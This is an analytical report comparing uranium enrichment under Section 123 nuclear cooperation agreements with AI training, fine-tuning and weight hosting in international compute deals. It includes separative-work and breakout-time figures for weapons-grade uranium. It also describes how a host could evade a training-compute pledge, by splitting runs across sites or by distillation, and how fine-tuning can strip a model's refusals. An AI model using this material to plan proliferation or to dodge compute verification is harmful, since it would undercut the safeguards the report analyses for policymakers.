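# Which AI activities correspond to uranium enrichment in dual-use compute deals

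## Background on enrichment, nuclear cooperation agreements and compute deals

A nuclear cooperation agreement sets the conditions on which one country supplies another with reactors, reactor fuel or nuclear technology. The conditions exist because some nuclear power technology can also make the explosive material for a bomb. Supplier governments have mostly responded by letting partners have reactors but prohibiting a few activities, above all uranium enrichment, or requiring prior consent for them. Such an activity is a *sensitive step*, the part of a civil programme closest to a weapon.

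Governments now also trade advanced AI chips, and data centres built on them, on negotiated terms. These *compute deals* raise a similar worry, since a data centre that serves banks and hospitals can also serve an army. It is an open question whether any AI activity has the same role in a compute deal as enrichment has in a nuclear agreement. The candidates are training the most capable models, hosting finished models and running particular jobs, though none may fit. Assessing them requires a detailed understanding of what enrichment is and why it suits that role.

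### What an enrichment plant does

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which are isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. A uranium-235 nucleus splits readily when a neutron strikes it and releases two or three more neutrons, so a sufficient concentration of uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, which uranium-238 cannot do by itself. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. The physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, puts the best level at around 5 percent for today's ordinary power reactors and nearly 20 percent for some advanced designs. Bomb designers prefer more than 90 percent.

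Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by their small difference in mass. Most plants now use gas centrifuges. A rotor spins a gaseous uranium compound at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas near the axis becomes very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, where each one passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

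The same gas centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a fuel plant differs from a bomb plant in how the operators connect the centrifuges. However, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that an operator can leave the connections unchanged, feed a fuel plant's product through the same cascade again, and start turning it into weapon material within days. The plant adjusts quickly because each machine holds only a few grams of gas and a few dozen stages are enough to reach weapon levels.

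### How much of the work is done early

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) equates one unit with one kilogram of separative work. The unit expresses how much sorting of heavy atoms from light ones a job involves, not the energy used or the quantity of uranium.

A plant takes in a mass F of feed and splits it into a mass P of product, richer in uranium-235, and a mass T of waste, the "tails", which is poorer. Let xf, xp and xt stand for the share of uranium-235 in each. Then:

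SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), with V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

The function V, which Wood and colleagues credit to Paul Dirac, assigns a value to a kilogram of uranium at each concentration. The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either one. The separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus the value of the feed. Because no uranium is lost, the masses satisfy F = P + T and F/P = (xp − xt)/(xf − xt).

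Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium (0.711 percent), with tails at 0.3 percent, requires 218.25 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.25 kilograms of tails. The value function V is 1.758 at 90 percent, 5.771 at 0.3 percent and 4.869 at 0.711 percent. Multiplying each value by the corresponding mass, then adding the product and tails terms and subtracting the feed term, gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU. The same calculation for feed at higher enrichment levels gives the following.

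| Feed | Feed needed for 1 kg at 90 percent | Work still to do | Share of the 193 SWU already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 SWU | none |
| 5 percent (reactor fuel) | 19 kg | 56 SWU | 71 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98 percent |

Holdren uses slightly different inputs (product at 93 percent, feed at 0.7 percent) and gets 202 SWU starting from natural uranium and 58 starting from reactor fuel, so again 71 percent of the work is already done by the time the uranium is reactor fuel. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly estimates that enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

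Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent, a level suitable for weapons, is done by the time it reaches 5 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and enrichment removes the uranium-238. At 5 percent, 19 of those 140 atoms remain, so a plant that makes reactor fuel has already removed 121 of them. At 20 percent, four remain.

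A civil enrichment plant sized to fuel a single large reactor could instead do the enrichment for about 15 gun-type bombs or 29 implosion weapons every year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor consumes about 20,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent each year, which on Holdren's figures takes 146,000 SWU and some 2,900 modern centrifuges. A simple gun-type bomb might need 50 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, or around 10,000 SWU, and a more efficient implosion weapon needs perhaps half that.

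Such a plant could also do this quickly, since it performs 400 SWU a day. In theory, it would need about 13 days to enrich enough natural uranium for one implosion weapon, and under four days if it started with its own stock of fuel. These figures are lower bounds because real operators would lose time switching over. They illustrate *breakout time*, the time a host would need to go from permitted activity to the forbidden product once it decided to.

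Small enrichment plants also pose a weapons risk. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had an estimated capacity of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to fuel its one power reactor, but Holdren calculates that 60,000 SWU would in theory have been enough for about six gun-type bombs a year.

### What a Section 123 agreement requires

The main US legal instrument for nuclear cooperation is Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. American companies may export reactors, critical reactor parts and reactor fuel only to countries with an agreement that meets its terms. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for Congress, notes that an agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it, and that each export still needs a licence. *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (Mintz and Sharp, 2026) counts 26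 agreements in force. An executive order of May 2025 directed officials to negotiate at least 19 more by the end of 2028.

Several of the terms refer to safeguards: the accounting, monitoring and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, sets nine requirements. It makes exceptions for military cooperation and, on some points, for states that already have nuclear weapons. An ordinary partner accepts that:

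1. safeguards will continue on everything supplied, and on nuclear material made with it, even if the agreement ends;
2. IAEA safeguards will cover all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whoever supplied it;
3. nothing supplied, and no material made with it, will serve a nuclear explosive, research on one, or any other military purpose;
4. the United States may demand the supplied items back if the partner detonates a nuclear device or abandons its IAEA safeguards;
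5. supplied items and restricted data will not pass to anyone else without American consent;
6. it will keep the material physically secure;
7. it will not enrich or reprocess supplied material, or material that has passed through supplied facilities, without prior American approval;
8. it will store plutonium and uranium above 20 percent only in places that the United States has approved in advance;
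9. anything it builds with supplied "sensitive nuclear technology" will fall under the same terms.

Reprocessing, listed alongside enrichment, is the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, and it is the other route to bomb material. The promise about explosives and military purposes is called a *peaceful-use assurance*. It bars a partner from using American-supplied nuclear material for any military purpose, including those unrelated to bombs.

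The president sends each agreement to Congress with an assessment of its proliferation risks. An agreement that meets all nine requirements takes effect after 90 days of continuous session, unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. The president may exempt an agreement from a requirement, but then Congress has to vote in favour of the agreement.

*Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Nephew, 2020) recounts that the 1954 law required safeguards, a promise not to use the goods for weapons or other military purposes, and a ban on passing them to others. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, having diverted material and equipment that the United States and Canada had supplied, and described the explosion as peaceful. Congress added most of the other terms now required in 1978, including that a partner get American approval before enriching uranium. This history matters for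 AI because nuclear cooperation started with roughly a bare promise of peaceful use, and Congress judged that insufficient.

### Consent to enrich and giving up enrichment

The enrichment requirement gives the United States a veto over what a partner does with American material, or with material that has been through American-supplied facilities. A companion provision from 1978 bars a recipient from enriching exported uranium without approval. Neither provision bans enrichment outright. A country that mined its own uranium and built its own centrifuges without American technology would not need US permission under these clauses. It would still have to put the plant under IAEA safeguards, which cover all of the country's peaceful nuclear material.

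The United States can also give broad consent. Under its revised agreement with Japan, which took effect in 1988, it agreed thirty years in advance to shipments of used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. For reprocessing at newer plants, the law sets a test based on breakout time. According to Kerr and Nikitin, officials must give most weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into an explosive.

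A partner that renounces enrichment promises not to enrich at all, whatever the origin of the uranium or the machines. Some experts want the United States to insist on this promise, but Kerr and Nikitin state that the Atomic Energy Act does not require it. Nephew traces it as a US negotiating aim to the George W. Bush administration, which in 2004 set out to stop sales of enrichment technology to countries that lacked it and later sought a clear renunciation in new Section 123 agreements. The United Arab Emirates agreed to one in 2009, which became known as the gold standard. In 2013, the Obama administration decided not to demand renunciation from every partner, and the agreement that Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 leaves a path to enrichment open. Mintz and Sharp see a contradiction in current US policy, which insists on zero enrichment in Iran but shows some tolerance for it elsewhere.

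A consent right covers goods, so the supplier must be able to trace those goods and whatever the partner makes with them. For a renunciation, which covers an activity, the parties must be able to define the activity, and someone must be able to check whether it is happening anywhere in the country. An AI activity might therefore suit one arrangement but not the other.

### Five features that make enrichment a usable sensitive step

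Plenty of dangerous activities would make poor sensitive steps, because nobody could define them, forgo them or check on them. Enrichment has served reasonably well on account of five features:

1. it is a bottleneck on the way to a weapon;
2. its civil and military outputs differ only in degree;
3. a host can enjoy nuclear power without it, because it can buy fuel;
4. it happens in identifiable plants;
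5. inspectors can measure its product.

This list is the report's own test, drawn from sources on enrichment, and later sections apply it to AI. A supplier wants to restrict an activity because it is a bottleneck and because permitted work can gradually become forbidden work. A host can accept the restriction because it can do without the activity. Without identifiable plants and a measurable product, no one could check compliance. Enrichment does not fully meet every criterion, so it would be unfair to require AI activities to do so.

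There is good evidence that producing fissile material is the bottleneck in building a nuclear weapon. Wood and colleagues call it the hardest step. The remaining steps may be quick; Holdren cites estimates that Iran would need a month to a year to fabricate weapons once it had the material. Because a country can use plutonium instead of enriched uranium, Section 123 and the gold standard both name reprocessing alongside enrichment. Restricting only one route would have been much less effective. The plutonium route requires both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and Holdren considers a reprocessing plant more demanding and harder to conceal than a centrifuge plant.

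Enriching uranium for reactors and for weapons differs only in degree, so no kind of centrifuge is safe to supply, which is the reason to restrict whole plants. The difference in degree also lets negotiators set a numerical limit. The IAEA separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium at 20 percent. Around that level a bomb becomes possible in theory, though the mass required makes it hardly practical. An agreement can cap enrichment there, or at 5 percent, but as the table above shows, a host that fully complies with a 20 percent cap may still have done nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

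Whether a host can do without enrichment is partly a political question, though the technical case is simple. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's reactor at Bushehr and takes it away after use, and the Canadian heavy-water reactor runs on natural uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear power how much more* gives an older count of 31 countries with power reactors and eleven with enrichment plants. Buying enriched fuel is also often cheaper. Yet Wood and colleagues estimate that enriching at home, even at three times the market price, would make nuclear electricity less than 10 percent more expensive, and a government might well pay that as insurance against a cut-off. They also observe that the fuel market has worked mainly among friendly countries. Some governments also resent being asked to give up a right that others keep.

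Identifiable plants are the weakest of the five, because enrichment is easy to locate mostly when the host country has declared where it is. The older technology, gaseous diffusion, filled enormous buildings and drew around 10,000 watts per square metre. A centrifuge hall draws about 160, which Wood and colleagues compare to a food-service business, and it leaks so little gas that the leak cannot be detected from more than a few kilometres away. Iran told the IAEA that its centrifuge programme had run in secret for more than 15 years when it came to light in 2002 and 2003. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the spread of the technology, cites Iran and North Korea as proof of how hard covert sites are to find.

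Measurement is much stronger. The SWU formula uses the mass and enrichment percentage of a uranium stock to estimate how far its owner is from a bomb. A leaked 2025 IAEA report put Iran's stock at 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium. From that figure alone, Holdren could calculate that Iran had already used about 55,000 SWU to produce it and would need some 1,500 more to reach 93 percent. Such estimates depend on access. In May 2026, after the 2025 strikes and the war that began in February 2026, Holdren wrote that it was impossible to say how close Iran was to having weapon material. Outsiders did not know how much of the stock was still within reach or how many centrifuges had survived.

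### Compute deals and the AI terms they involve

In a compute deal, one country (the supplier) allows advanced AI chips, or data centres built on them, to go to another (the host) on stated terms. "Compute" means computing power. In November 2026 the United States agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced semiconductors to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Washington had relaxed its export controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, which made it easier to sell the country Nvidia's AI chips, as well as military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in exchange.

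A current AI model consists largely of *weights*, a very long list of numbers. *Training* is the computation that produces or changes those numbers, and developers measure its size as *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations, for example 10^26. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. *Inference* means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. Large-scale training and inference both take place on *clusters*, groups of chips linked to work on one task. A *workload* is a particular job on a cluster, such as a training run or a service for one customer. Because the weights are a file, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model in any country, regardless of where it was trained. An operator can also use the same cluster for training one month and inference the next, for a civilian or military customer.

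## Is training a frontier model like enriching uranium?

Training is the AI activity that writers most often compare with enrichment. The best-known version appears in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which compares the steps in producing enriched uranium with those in producing a trained model. Miners and mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, could potentially be monitored, and yield something with safe and harmful uses.

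A single chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant, because training processes data on chips without transforming the chips or using them up. Sastry and colleagues make this correction in a footnote, since the analogy, taken literally, puts chips in the place of uranium.

The correction matters for compute deals because the United States exports reactor fuel but has tried to limit the spread of enrichment plants. If chips correspond to centrifuges, a compute deal gives the host the equivalent of an enrichment plant, and the supplier can only restrict how the host uses it.

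Sastry and colleagues concede that the comparison has several limits. An inspector can infer a fairly narrow set of uses from uranium's enrichment level, whereas a highly capable model has a much wider variety of uses. Chips are not radactive, so they are harder to detect at borders, and many uranium inspection methods would not work on them. The nuclear rules also took decades of crises and hard bargaining to build. Sastry and colleagues consider the release of model weights another significant limit. Knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one, but someone with moderate expertise and a published set of weights can skip training. However, chip production is more concentrated. Each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production are carried out by a single company.

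Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, restates the analogy in support of an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Critics had objected that AI is intangible software. Belfield agrees that the finished model is intangible, but argues that training it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, so governments could monitor and control training much as they do centrifuge enrichment. Belfield states that this argument assumes progress will keep coming largely from more computing power. Significant algorithmic improvements, or advances in training across many sites, would greatly weaken it.

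Critics of such comparisons usually reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of their uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity. Learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful, so it is worth checking each of the five features of enrichment to see where training differs.

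### The five features applied to training

Training is a bottleneck for building a frontier model from scratch. It is the most compute-intensive part of development, and Belfield thinks international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies in the world. Training is less of a bottleneck for a government that wants a militarily useful system. Some specialised models perform impressively with far less compute than frontier models, and Sastry and colleagues list small models with dangerous capabilities among the problems that compute controls would not solve. A government can also obtain a frontier model by copying or stealing its weights. Enrichment also has an alternative, the plutonium route, but negotiators could restrict it by naming reprocessing in the same clause.

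Differences of degree are harder to judge. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, so negotiators could write a number into an agreement, as they do with 20 percent enrichment. Ordinary power reactors need nothing close to weapons-grade uranium, so an enrichment cap can restrict military use without affecting them. But banks and hospitals may well want the best AI model available, and so may an army. A cap on training compute therefore restricts civil and military users at the same level, as an enrichment cap would if power stations ran on weapons-grade fuel.

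Training is more like enrichment in that a host country can do without it. A country can run models that others trained, just as it can buy reactor fuel rather than enrich its own uranium. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends roughly this division of labour, with the United States and its closest allies keeping frontier training and other partners receiving "subfrontier" compute. It also recommends that the United States support useful AI applications, partly so that partners feel less need for frontier compute of their own.

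The host still worries about being cut off, and Egan notes that even close allies have called for AI compute that does not come from the United States. But a host with a copy of the weights has some protection that a buyer of reactor fuel lacks. A reactor uses up its fuel, whereas a model keeps working after the supplier stops sending new models, although it will soon be out of date.

A large training run also needs an identifiable plant, typically thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 1,400 watts for its Blackwell Ultra chip, so 35,000 chips at full power would draw 49 megawatts before cooling, which is much harder to hide than a centrifuge hall. In a compute deal, the supplier should already know where it sent the chips. But locating the data centre does not show whether it is being used for training, because the same cluster can switch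 between training and inference.

The analogy is weakest on measurement. Training compute and separative work both describe the effort put in. With uranium, inspectors can also measure the enriched product and calculate the work from it, as in Holdren's estimate for Iran. They can't do the same with a model's weights. The size of the file roughly indicates how much compute each training step used, but not how many steps there were. Two models with the same training compute can also differ widely in what they can do. Evaluators can test a model's capabilities, but they get scores on chosen tasks rather than a single physical quantity.

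### How quickly a cluster could break out

Suppose a host has promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations and then decides to break its promise. The time it needs is:

time = operations / (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that chips achieve in a real run, where they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of 35,000 chips of the kind in NVIDIA's GB300 systems, each capable of 5×10^15 operations a second, would perform 7×10^19 useful operations a second. It would take 1.43 million seconds, or about 17 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

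The chip's speed depends on how precisely it represents each number. NVIDIA lists 5×10^15 operations a second for the Blackwell Ultra chip in 8-bit arithmetic, which matches the example. NVIDIA also lists 720×10^15 for a rack of 72 such chips, or 10×10^15 per chip, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the numbers. Ordinary training runs make little use of it. The rack's 16-bit figure appears to include the same doubling, which would leave 2.5×10^15 per chip for a developer who trains in that more precise format. The chip reaches 15×10^15 in 4-bit arithmetic, though NVIDIA presents that format mainly as a way to run finished models cheaply.

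| Assumptions | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 35,000 chips, 8-bit, 40 percent utilisation | 17 days |
| The same in 16-bit | 33 days |
| The same in 16-bit at 30 percent utilisation | 44 days |
| The same in 4-bit at 40 percent utilisation | 5.5 days |
| 10,000 chips, 8-bit, 40 percent utilisation | 58 days |
| 500,000 chips, 8-bit, 40 percent utilisation | 28 hours |

The last row uses the number of advanced NVIDIA chips that, according to Egan, the United States planned to let the United Arab Emirates import each year. The 28-hour figure is an extreme case, because those chips might not all be of this type and no operator would use all of them for a single run.

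Seventeen days is close to the 13 days that an enrichment plant sized to supply a reactor would need, in theory, to make enough uranium for one implosion weapon. Both figures are lower bounds. The host would also have to gather data, run smaller experiments and recover from failures, and an inexperienced team might spend far longer on this work than on the final run. However, switching a cluster from inference to training doesn't require new pipework, as converting an enrichment plant might. NVIDIA advertises its management software as bringing "instant agility for inference and training".

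To keep the breakout time at six months or more under the assumptions in the first row, a supplier would have to limit the host to about 3,200 chips, well under 1 percent of the planned annual imports to the Emirates. For a deal as large as the Emirates' one, a cap on chip numbers could not provide the kind of warning time that US officials look for when they consider consent to reprocessing, so the supplier would have to rely on detecting the training run within days.

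### Why a compute threshold drifts

The calculation shows how fast a host could reach a certain number of operations. It is less clear how capable the resulting model would be, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. Uranium enriched to 90 percent was suitable for a bomb in 1945 and will be in 2045, but no physical law fixes what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do. Regulators use a compute threshold as a proxy because they cannot observe a model's capability before it exists.

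In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and tests on one numerical scale to compare models from different years that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years a developer would need only one thirty-sixth of the operations to reach the same capability, or about 3×10^24 instead of 10^26. The cluster in the example could do that in half a day, or a host could take the full 17 days and use only about 1,000 chips, which fill 14 racks.

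Egan reports an older, slower estimate, in which the compute needed for a given capability halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall eightfold over two years, from 10^26 to about 1.3×10^25. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than four, so anyone setting a threshold would want to know which is more accurate. Under either estimate, a host could respect a 10^26 limit for two years and end up with a model well beyond the capability the negotiators had meant to rule out.

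There is now direct evidence that this has happened at the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. That is less than five times Belfield's figure of 2×10^25 for GPT-4, a 2023 model. A host with the same methods could have trained such models without breaking a 10^26 pledge.

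However, developers guard their methods closely, so a host would not automatically have them. "Most" also leaves room for larger models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models had probably used more than 10^26, and guessed that even with the newest methods a developer would need about that much to match Claude Fable 5.0. These are an outsider's guesses, since Anthropic has not published totals for individual models. If they are right, 10^26 still barely separates the very top models from the rest.

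Regulators have responded to the drift with conflicting proposals. Belfield expected the 10^26 threshold to rise over time so that it would continue to affect only a few frontier systems. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic drafted a bill that used the lower figure, and the investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

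Sacks has a point about the number of models. The EU's AI Act already uses a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to deal with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

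The disagreement is partly about what the threshold is for. A supplier that wants to keep its lead over the host should raise the limit as its own models grow, while a supplier that fears a particular capability, such as skill at breaking into computers, should lower the limit each year because that capability takes less and less compute to achieve. A compute deal could easily have both aims, and no single fixed limit would suit both for long. Enrichment limits avoid this problem because the dangerous level of enrichment does not change.

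Supporters of compute thresholds generally defend them only as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them to pick out models for notification and further testing, and recommends that regulators update them and combine them with other measures. Some errors are acceptable in a filter because a closer look follows. A pledge not to train leaves less room for error, since the host needs to know in advance exactly what would break it. A deal could schedule regular revisions of the number, but the host would then be accepting a restriction without knowing how far it might later extend.

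### What counts as training

Even with the right compute limit, a deal would still have to specify which operations count towards it. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection. Developers now rely much more on other methods, which existing rules often leave out. A plausible rule for a compute deal might forbid the host from training any model with more than 10^26 operations in total, and define training as any computation that changes a model's weights. Four common practices fit that rule badly.

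Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. It changes the weights, so it counts as training under the rule. Whether it is forbidden depends on whether the rule counts the original developer's operations. If it does, a hospital that slightly adjusts an imported model trained with 10^26 operations has broken the host's pledge. If only the new operations count, almost no fine-tuning would come near the limit, so a host could substantially improve a frontier model without reaching it. Negotiators could set a lower limit for added operations, but they would then have a second limit to update over time.

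Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty, because most of the computation can be inference. The model attempts many tasks, a grading program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Making the attempts is inference. By a common approximation, a model needs about two operations per weight to generate each fragment of text and about six to learn from one. A developer who generates ten attempts for every one used in learning therefore uses more than three-quarters of the operations for inference.

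On a strict reading of the rule, only the remaining quarter counts as training. The rule could instead cover all computation done to change the weights. Developers can evidently keep such totals, since backslashN relays a clarification from McCandlish that Anthropic's figures include the stages after pretraining. An outside inspector would find the total harder to measure, because the operations a model runs when practising on coding problems look much the same as those it runs when solving them for customers.

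A limit on training that left out reinforcement learning would have a large gap. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3, a model trained to reason at length, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. The companies used different data and test settings, so the comparison between models is rough, but it suggests that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, as Kaplan also warns.

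Distillation uses the outputs of an existing model, the "teacher", to train a new one, the "student", which can come close to the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. The student's training counts under the rule but may fall far below the limit. The rule does not count the teacher's inference or the operations used to train the teacher, possibly in another country and by a company that never agreed to help. Egan notes a widespread belief that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or through conversations in Silicon Valley. R1 appeared a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well. The belief is unproven, but the short delay fits the general pattern that following takes far fewer resources than leading.

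Distillation has no counterpart in enrichment, because a country cannot enrich its own uranium by examining someone else's. In a compute deal, a host with ordinary customer access to a frontier model has some of what it needs to train a good model itself, and a rule on training compute would not count that help. The rule could also count the operations the frontier model uses to produce training examples, but only if someone could tell requests for those examples from normal use.

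Training spread over several sites is the simplest of these practices to classify. It is training, and the total number of operations is the same wherever the chips are. Counting those operations is harder. Suppose a host divides the 35,000 chips equally among five data centres. In 17 days each site performs only 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit, and each would need 83 days to reach 10^26 alone. A rule that applied to each data centre would miss the run, so the rule has to apply to the model. Sastry and colleagues allow for this by defining a cluster as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even across long distances. They add that developers usually keep the chips together because communication between distant sites is inefficient. If that halved utilisation, the run would take 33 days instead of 17, a delay that would hardly prevent it. If the sites are in different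 countries, an agreement would also need to state whether a host breaks its pledge by contributing a fifth of the operations to a model that someone else trains abroad.

One way around these problems is to stop counting individual runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing by workload, measured in chip-hours, and publish how much of it goes to research that makes models more capable. Computing used to generate attempts for reinforcement learning or examples for a student model could then be restricted, whether or not it changes any weights itself. But someone would have to judge what each job is for, whereas IAEA inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample without asking what the operator intended.

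### Fine-tuning a civilian model for military use

Fine-tuning can also be compared more closely to enrichment. Producing reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Similarly, a host that fine-tunes a civilian model for targeting or intelligence analysis starts with most of the work done and can use equipment it already has.

Far less of the work remains than with uranium. Tuning a model with 300 billion weights on military examples containing a billion fragments of text takes 1.8×10^21 operations, at six operations per weight for each fragment. This is about 0.002 percent of 10^26, compared with the 29 percent of separative work that remains at 5 percent enrichment. A single rack of 72 chips could finish in three and a half hours at the speed and utilisation used above. Collecting and checking the examples would take much longer than the computation.

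A civilian model may also need no further training for military use. Reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent cannot explode, so a country that wants a bomb must enrich it further. But a civilian model that can write software, summarise reports and interpret images can do the same for an army immediately. Fine-tuning might teach it the army's formats and terminology, or remove its trained refusals to help with weapons, but much useful military work requires neither.

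Fine-tuning does not move a model along a scale as enrichment moves uranium. Adapting a model for a haulage company can take the same number of operations as adapting it for an army's supply corps, with only the data and the customer differing. A limit on training compute would therefore do little to prevent military fine-tuning unless it were low enough to prevent civilian fine-tuning too. The large, expensive training run happened earlier, often in the supplier's country, and the host received the resulting weights as a file.

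## Is hosting model weights like holding enriched uranium?

On a rival mapping, the weights are the enriched uranium, and the sensitive step is keeping them on the host's soil, whoever trained the model. NPSGlobal's *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* makes this comparison most directly, calling weights the "fissile core" of AI. The diagram in which Sastry and colleagues compare training with enrichment also fits this view, since it puts the trained model in the place of low-enriched or highly enriched uranium.

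Section 123 nuclear agreements restrict possession as well as production, through terms on storage and transfer. A compute deal could include similar clauses for frontier weights. Negotiators would still have to specify which models the clauses covered, but they would no longer need to decide whether fine-tuning or distillation counts as training, because the clauses would govern where the weights are and who can read them.

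### What hosting involves

A model with 300 billion weights, the size used in the fine-tuning example, takes up 600 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit network link in eight minutes. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of a group of chips and keeps them there while the chips answer requests. A company that runs its model on chips in Abu Dhabi must therefore have a copy of the weights there.

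People in the building may not be able to read that copy. The operator can encrypt the files on disk, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and an ordinary machine then exposes them to whoever controls it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that exposure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes it as hardware-based technology that protects data during processing. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's owner cannot normally read. A key server, which may be in another country, releases the key only after the chip proves that it is genuine and running approved software. IFP cites Google's Distributed Cloud as a service that runs models on a customer's premises while limiting the customer's access to the weights.

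Custody of the keys matters at least as much as the location of the files.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | What the host gains by seizing the site |
|---|---|---|
| Users send requests to a data centre abroad | Supplier | No site to seize |
| Supplier runs the model locally and keeps the keys abroad | Supplier | Chips and unreadable files |
| Supplier runs the model locally and keeps the keys on site | Supplier's local staff | Chips and probably the weights |
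| Host runs the model and holds the keys | Host | Nothing it does not already have |

A thief who copies encrypted files can't use them without the key, so the better targets are the running chips, the key server and the staff. A government that seizes a whole data centre can cut off the guards and the network, but the chips lose the decrypted weights when the power goes off, and the supplier can refuse to release the key again. The chips would still be valuable because they can run other models. A government with the hardware, good engineers and enough time might also find a way around protections that the chips' makers did not design to withstand months of physical attack.

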